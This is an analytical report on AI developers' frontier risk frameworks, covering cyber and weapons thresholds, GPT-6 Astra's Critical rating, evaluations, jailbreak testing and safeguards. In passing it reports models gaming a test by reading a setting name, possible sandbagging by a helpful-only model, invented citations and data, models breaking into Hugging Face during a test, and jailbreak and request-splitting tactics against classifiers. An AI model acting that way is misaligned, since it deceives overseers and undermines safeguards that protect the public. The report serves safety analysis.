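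Stein-Perlman did not think this made High useless. He considered biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes as long as the developer could withdraw the model, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale. This argument is reasonable for most chemical attacks, which would alert the developer while the harm stayed local. It is weaker for a pathogen that spreads, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic. It also doesn't apply to a stolen model, which the developer can't withdraw.

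OpenAI could answer the criticism by specifying what share of novices a model must enable to cross the threshold, but a very small share would be almost impossible to test. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and they could not let anyone attempt a real weapon. If it enabled one in ten, they would need only about 30. So a company could set a testable number only by putting the threshold fairly high, and in the example a one-in-ten chance for novices would already mean half a million deaths.

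### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it dropped fixed tests in 2024, it reasoned that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. For example, a company might set its threshold at a certain score on a biology exam and later find that models with high scores were little help in a laboratory. It would then have to impose expensive, unnecessary safeguards or break its own rule. Google DeepMind similarly says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

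Leaving out some details also has a security benefit, because attackers could use a full description of Google DeepMind's reference scenarios to learn which routes its experts consider most promising. The company could show the full scenarios to a trusted outside reviewer, but that would not help the public judge its decisions.

Anthropic admits that flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are good enough. Until they do, two companies could assess equally dangerous models in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

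These arguments justify flexible tests much better than flexible thresholds. The question of which test best predicts success in a laboratory is scientific, and the answer will change. But a company chooses how many additional deaths it is prepared to risk before it must act, and it could state that number now, even as a rough range, and revise it later. OpenAI could do so in the next version of its framework.

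## Cyberattack thresholds and the first model rated Critical

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in any risk area. The rating was for hacking, where OpenAI has two thresholds and Google DeepMind has one.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Targets | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks | Not stated |
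| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | Find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them | Many hardened, critical systems in real use | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (second route) | Devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish | Hardened | Someone sets a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated |

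A hardened system has extra layers of defence. An up-to-date web browser, for example, keeps each website's code from reaching the rest of the computer. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

At High, the main danger is that there would be more attacks. A criminal group with a few skilled hackers can attack only a limited number of companies at once, and a model that did the hackers' work could multiply that number without inventing anything new. At Critical, OpenAI worries that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. The company considers new methods and zero-day exploits the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

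OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would result. Suppose a model could break into every major browser by itself, but the browsers' makers used it first and fixed every flaw it found. The model would still have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind could account for the fixes when estimating harm and place the same model below its critical capability level (CCL).

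OpenAI's approach is easier to test than one based on expected harm, because experts can give a model a real browser and watch what happens. But OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", and both words mattered for Astra.

### Google's models and the alert threshold

Several Gemini models have reached the alert threshold that Google DeepMind sets below its cyber CCL, but none is known to have reached the CCL itself. Google DeepMind used to test for two cyber levels, one for autonomous attacks and one for uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded a Google model that had reached neither level but had crossed the alert threshold for uplift. Gemini 3 Pro also crossed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but got the same rating, according to the company's model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1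 Pro Model Card*. These ratings predate the Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026, so they don't show whether Google's newest models have reached the CCL.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL and makes a response plan. If the model still seems far from the CCL and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first alert came too early. But once several models in a row have set off the alert, it no longer helps people outside the company tell how much closer each one is to the CCL.

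### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

Anthropic has no cyber threshold but still tests its models' hacking skills, watches for attackers among its users and sometimes limits access. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute said the company's tests included nearly a hundred practice challenges and three simulated networks. In June 2026, two months after limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

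Anthropic held back a model over its hacking ability four months before OpenAI did, but it did not say in advance what would justify a wider release. Outsiders could see in June that the new version had stronger safeguards, but they had no earlier standard to judge them against.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. Its strongest model before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinions.

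Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could act through software tools, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

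OpenAI was already slowing other work after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, an incident that did not involve Astra. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

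The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard for safeguards. Fortune described this as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new controls, while other work on Astra continued.

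OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards during development and had them ready by the time it was sure of the rating. The framework allows this argument because it doesn't explain what counts as specifying a standard, or whether development must also stop when a model is only suspected of being Critical. But a company that can keep developing a model until it is certain of the rating has a reason to test slowly. The documents OpenAI published with Astra also describe the protections for that model, rather than a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

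### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty code, a short description and the fix, and has five attempts to build a working exploit. One complete success earns full credit.

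OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and wrote far less text.

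Both sets start from known flaws, but the first route to Critical requires the model to find unknown ones. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for the rating. Astra's behavior during the second test is stronger evidence, because it found two zero-day flaws and used them in its exploits without being asked to look for any.

OpenAI's experts tested that ability directly on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours.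 Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran its own evaluations. The table compares two of them with two more of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
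| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit software similar to that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete long attacks with many steps (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-day flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let an outsider without a password read and change any data in a widely used cloud system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

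That result is hard to reconcile with the threshold's wording. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat two hardened targets, which is not obviously "many", and the outside testers saw it defeat none. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or given Astra less time and fewer helpers. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

The Critical rating still seems right as a precaution. Astra had done by itself, on very widely used software, what normally takes a skilled human researcher. A company that waited for success against many such targets would probably recognise the danger too late. Rating Astra too high would mainly have caused delay and stricter safeguards, while rating it too low might have led OpenAI to release it with safeguards meant for a model much less capable of hacking.

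### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads from computer to computer through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also assumed attackers would split their work into harmless-looking requests across several conversations or accounts.

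As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, even disguised ones. Classifiers then look for what the model fails to refuse. Some of them monitor patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check determines whether to block it.

Other classifiers scan whole conversations. A fast one picks out those about hacking, and a slower model that can reason about the content decides whether an answer breaks the rules. For users without special access, this system also blocks some work that the model answering them is trained to allow, such as large-scale searches for flaws.

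When an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a more cautious mode that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI then also monitors more of the account's activity. In more serious cases, it can suspend or ban the account.

### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's refusals were not limited to attacks it had seen in training.

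The comparison with Sol is less impressive than it looks because the prompts came from attacks on older models, whose low scores OpenAI says are to be expected. Attacks designed for Astra may succeed more often. Astra's refusals in this test were also least reliable on cyber, the area where OpenAI rates it most dangerous. It refused more than 97% of the biological prompts and about 95% to 98% of the violent ones.

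The figure also isn't the chance that an attack on the finished product will fail. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, which would stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker might repeat the same mistake or find a method that nearly always works. Repeated attempts could also lead OpenAI to restrict the account.

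OpenAI's tests of the whole system are more relevant. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden requests without making the model much worse at hacking, and none succeeded. The firms could see which safeguards had blocked them, an advantage over ordinary attackers. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them, but the discovery suggests that more remain.

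### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

OpenAI gives vetted security workers looser safeguards through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. According to Claw Times, the programme began as a pilot in February 2026. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by proving their identity. At the Daybreak Blue level, each user must also turn on stronger account security, because a stolen account would give an attacker the same access.

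Users can do far more with Daybreak Blue than under the standard safeguards. Security workers often build a harmless demonstration exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous and how urgently it needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

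A security worker without this access therefore loses most of Astra's help with two ordinary parts of the job. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced work and planned to widen it through Daybreak Blue. Before release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

People who do no security work may notice the safeguards too. A long-running task can set off the separate system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a program uses Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task is stopped. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

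Google has taken a similar approach with its Fairwind Program, which gives selected governments, companies and security partners access to advanced Gemini models for finding and fixing flaws, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Some partners also get a specialised cyber model that other customers can't use. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* presents this as a way for defenders to strengthen their systems before new threats arrive.

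Their head start depends on what everyone else can already use. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported that the restricted model found 55 confirmed problems in V8, only 17% more than the 47 found by the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash, although both the standard model and one of Anthropic's missed ten of the 55. If this test is typical, Google's restriction denies attackers a modest advantage. OpenAI's much larger gap comes from the safeguards on a single model, so an attacker who got past them would gain far more.

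### The same skill on both sides

These programmes exist because developers often cannot tell from a request what the user intends. A bank's security team and a thief targeting the bank may both ask whether someone could exploit a certain flaw. A classifier that processes only the question must either allow both requests or block both. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body for AI developers, says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding which safeguards are enough.

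The best argument for wide access is that a fix can protect everyone who uses the software, and an exploit stops working once people install the fix. If defenders find the flaws first, a more capable model could leave the world safer. OpenAI and Irregular both reported the flaws Astra found so that the software's makers could repair them.

But repairs take time to reach people, and some hospitals and factories run equipment they can't easily update. An attacker needs only one flaw the defenders have missed. These are reasons to give defenders access first, as OpenAI and Google have done, at least for models that can find many new flaws quickly. The drawback is that the companies decide who counts as a defender, and a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may find it harder to qualify than a large bank.

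Limiting access does little to stop attackers who don't need the best models. Some developers publish their models' weights, and OpenAI's rules don't apply when an attacker runs one of those models on their own computer. An attacker could also buy access from one of OpenAI's customers. The refusals and classifiers would still apply, but OpenAI would be judging the customer who resold the access instead of the attacker.

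The Frontier Model Forum says attackers have already begun to use AI, but it also warns that cyber risks are easy to overstate. TechRepublic mentions a zero-day exploit, made with AI assistance, that Google documented in May 2026, though one case doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Most organisations don't search for new flaws in the software they use, so they would benefit from Astra mainly by installing the fixes that others produce. Maintainers of browsers, operating systems and other widely used software gain most from direct access, because each flaw they repair protects everyone who installs the update.

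## How a company decides that a model has crossed a weapons threshold

Companies rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because they cannot ask volunteers to make one. They test what the model knows, ask experts to probe it, and run trials in which people write plans or do harmless laboratory work with and without its help. Laboratory trials come closest to a real attack but take months. Knowledge tests are quick and cheap but give much weaker evidence of what a person could do with the model.

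### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used exam, covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged about 22%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to its June 2026 system card, the document on testing and safety that Anthropic publishes with a major release.

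OpenAI uses virology questions from the same organisation, SecureBio, in one of its four tests for the High biological threshold. For each test, OpenAI has chosen a score that would suggest a model has reached High. In three of the four, this is roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reach. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Score suggesting High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
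|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three passes out of four and treated Astra as High, but it doesn't say how many passes are enough. Astra beat the expert benchmark on unpublished protocols but missed it on published ones, where its training data should have helped more. A different mix of tests could therefore have produced a different count. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

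High scores can be a misleading guide to what a novice could do with a model's help. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert user can spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that a novice may not be able to do either. Scores also depend on the marking scheme. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81, because it wrote shorter answers that left out small steps the scheme rewarded. Anthropic did not consider this a real decline in ability.

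For its Critical threshold, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict how proteins and viruses will behave, mostly using unpublished laboratory data. Astra failed all four tests. OpenAI says the passing scores are preliminary and difficult to set. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, since a model that can't predict the effect of small changes to a protein probably can't design a new pathogen, while one that can might still fail at the rest of the project.

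Even a carefully designed test can give away part of the answer. In an older OpenAI test, models had to find the working proteins among five candidates without being told how many there were. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some early versions of its models had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that exactly one protein worked. OpenAI is retiring that test.

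### Getting a model to show its full ability

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. Testers do this by giving the model suitable tools, plenty of computing time and well-written instructions. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse.

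How refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes a test. Astra's scores on the 60-question test imply that it got 38 questions right, declined to answer 16 fully and got 6 wrong. It scores 63% and fails if the 16 count as wrong, but scores 90% and passes if they count as right. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability. But a model that refused everything would get full marks, and OpenAI warns that some of Astra's large gains on these tests mostly reflect its safety training. Testing a helpful-only model would avoid most of this problem. OpenAI already uses one in its tests for the Critical threshold and could use one for High too. Some reluctance may remain even then. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos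 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, though the company thought this made little difference to its conclusions.

Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific knowledge, experience with AI and often several attempts. A company therefore needs to watch novices use the model to test whether it helps them, and needs skilled teams to test whether it helps develop novel weapons.

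### Probing by experts

In expert red teaming, specialists try to use the model at each stage of developing a weapon and rate how much it helps. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used its own panel and one from the consulting firm Deloitte. Two biologists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. The experts also found faults that a fixed exam would probably miss. The model invented citations and data, preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and often carried out a request even after noticing a scientific flaw in it.

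These ratings partly reflect the skill of the experts, who can correct the model's mistakes as they go. Some of them also judged the feasibility of attack scenarios they had helped the model produce. Anthropic can't check those judgements by building the weapons, so it doesn't know whether the designs would work.

The panels are also small. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, says the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. With three people, one unusually impressed or sceptical expert could change the overall finding.

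### Trials of plans on paper

A trial with a control group can separate the model's contribution from what people could do anyway. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic described trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes.

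A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI, so models had probably become more useful since then. Still, Anthropic's groups had only 8 to 10 people each. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which reports those group sizes, recorded no such trial at the six other developers it examined. Even with a good plan, an attacker also still faces much of the difficulty of an attack, such as obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and persisting through failures.

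Researchers have also tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without scientific backgrounds to answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience to complete coding tasks. This method shows whether novices can get good answers from a model, but not whether they could use those answers in a laboratory.

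For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested teams with more expertise. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI expert to defend crops against an imagined engineered disease. Only three specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

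This was Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence that the model might replace rare experts. But every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it, and the graders only estimated the time saved. In another trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high help at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

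A chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reported a significant benefit from the model, but a control group of three is too small to show how large that benefit was.

### Laboratory trials

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

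Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three used a harmless virus to model the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

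Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Their largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

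The main result is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people in each group. The results do make a very large benefit from the 2025 models unlikely, at least for novices who use them the way these participants did.

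The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Of those who had AI, 40% never uploaded an image, although a model can often help more if it can see an experiment. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hands-on techniques are easier to learn by watching.

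*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial partly supports this argument, since nine novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. However, a real attacker would have to do much more, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

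### Alert thresholds and retesting

Companies test at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between assessments. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a critical level corresponded to 80 points on some test and models usually gained 5 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 75 or lower. If the usual gain doubled to 10 points, the company would need to lower the alert threshold to 70 or test twice as often. Its framework allows for both responses. The company bases the alerts on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores, and defines them only for its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), not for the lower Tracked Capability Levels.

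Google DeepMind must do a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, although it can make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks for meaningful new abilities and does another full assessment if these could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small improvements should eventually lead to a new assessment.

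OpenAI's framework calls for assessing every frontier model the company plans to release, and internal agents that substantially advance what its models can do. OpenAI must also reassess a model if a change in how people can use it, such as letting customers retrain it, makes the earlier findings out of date. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must also publish an analysis of how the new model changes those risks. None of the three companies gives a number for how much improvement requires a new assessment, so each decides when its models have changed enough to need one.

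### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because, as test results improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training make weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

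Both companies had reversed the burden of proof. A company that thinks there is a 30% chance its model has crossed a threshold must add safeguards now under the "cannot rule out" rule, rather than wait for proof. This makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. But nobody can rule out a danger completely, and neither company has said how small the chance must be before it can ignore the danger.

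Other developers have followed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report that found several leading AI companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic now applies the precaution by default, saying it would treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the non-novel weapons threshold unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI has left more room to revise its decision. It said further laboratory studies might eventually overturn Astra's High rating.

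### Which thresholds current models have crossed

By late 2026, both companies treated their strongest models as having crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the upper one.

| Model | Date of finding | Lower threshold (non-novel or High) | Upper threshold (novel or Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but close |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
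| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

These findings concern only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its weapons CCL in February 2026, before it introduced the lower Tracked Capability Level or released the Gemini 4 models.

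Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered these models and Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, the report described biological risk as low but not negligible, and its evidence on model capabilities largely repeated the Mythos 5 system card. The report also cited the estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit from 2025 models. That figure did not worry Mowshowitz much. He was more concerned about a tenfold speed-up or models that let people do things they could not otherwise do.

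The hardest judgement was whether Mythos 5 had crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it rarely came up with truly new approaches and showed poor judgement over long projects. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

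The wording of the threshold probably affected the outcome. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. In late May, it narrowed the threshold to models that can replace scarce experts. In June, it said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced groups' work and "materially increase their chances of success", which would seem to meet the February standard. Mowshowitz thought that replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one.

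Anthropic also did not apply the "cannot rule out" rule to Mythos 5, although it had applied the rule in 2025. It was uncertain about Mythos 5 but concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic still added new biological safeguards to the public version, Claude Fable 5, which reduced the practical effect of this decision. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

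### Fast tests and slow trials

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that testing could no longer clearly establish the level of biological risk. Models pass so many quick tests that the results can't show the risk is low, but a high score doesn't prove it is high either. Laboratory trials could settle the question, but by the time one finishes, developers have released stronger models.

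Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. By then, Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6, which none of the participants had used. Anthropic rewrote its policy six days after the results came out. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk.

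Critics accept much of this diagnosis but want better tests. The review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that slow expert assessments may become impractical as models improve faster. It recommends that Anthropic recruit more experts, and objects that the company had developed no new automated tests for novel weapons since at least 28 May 2026. OpenAI has shown that a developer can replace its tests. It introduced three for its Critical threshold as it retired two old ones. Mowshowitz would let companies loosen a threshold, but only for much stronger reasons than they need now.

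A late trial can still show how much to trust the quick tests, though Anthropic is right about the delay. By mid-2025, models had beaten human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet they did not clearly help novices finish the laboratory work. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a novice threshold. Repeating the trial with newer models could show which test scores, if any, correlate with greater success in the laboratory.

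Companies could also make the trials more useful by keeping one running and giving new participants the newest model, so that each result was a few months old at most. Counting the steps people complete, as well as how many people finish, would give clearer results from the same number of participants. Meanwhile, a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold has reason to apply the "cannot rule out" rule, which it can do without changing the threshold.

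## Safeguards against users seeking chemical or biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both give the public access to models that they treat as having crossed their lower weapons thresholds, so they rely on safeguards to stop the few users who want dangerous help from getting it.

### What each framework requires

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, and controls on who may use a model without such classifiers. Anthropic also keeps looking for jailbreaks through its own testing, rewards for outsiders who find them, and intelligence about attackers. It expects these measures to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

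This promise sets a minimum standard for the safeguards but doesn't cap the risk. If a classifier stops the same share of attacks as it did in 2025 but the model behind it has become far more capable, more risk remains. Anthropic's May 2025 policy came closer to limiting the risk itself. It required testing to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to show that it would fix jailbreaks promptly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working. Anthropic set no pass mark for the tests because the right one depended on how good its monitoring was and how fast it could fix jailbreaks.

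For each plausible route to severe harm that it knows of, OpenAI must be able to support at least one of three claims: malicious users can't get the help they seek from the model (robustness), OpenAI will catch them in time (usage monitoring), or they won't have access to the model (trust-based access). OpenAI also chooses how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. Its examples of measures include how much effort expert testers need to find a jailbreak, how long its staff take to fix one, and how easily a tester can open many accounts without detection.

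Under OpenAI's framework, one claim about safeguards can be enough for a given route to harm, which seems too lenient for biological weapons. If monitoring catches someone a day after the model has given them complete instructions, OpenAI can't take the instructions back.

Google DeepMind specifies a procedure but not which safeguards to use. Its staff develop safeguards, which may include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and identity checks. They then test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. A governance body must accept this estimate before general release. Later incidents can lead to the assessment being reopened.

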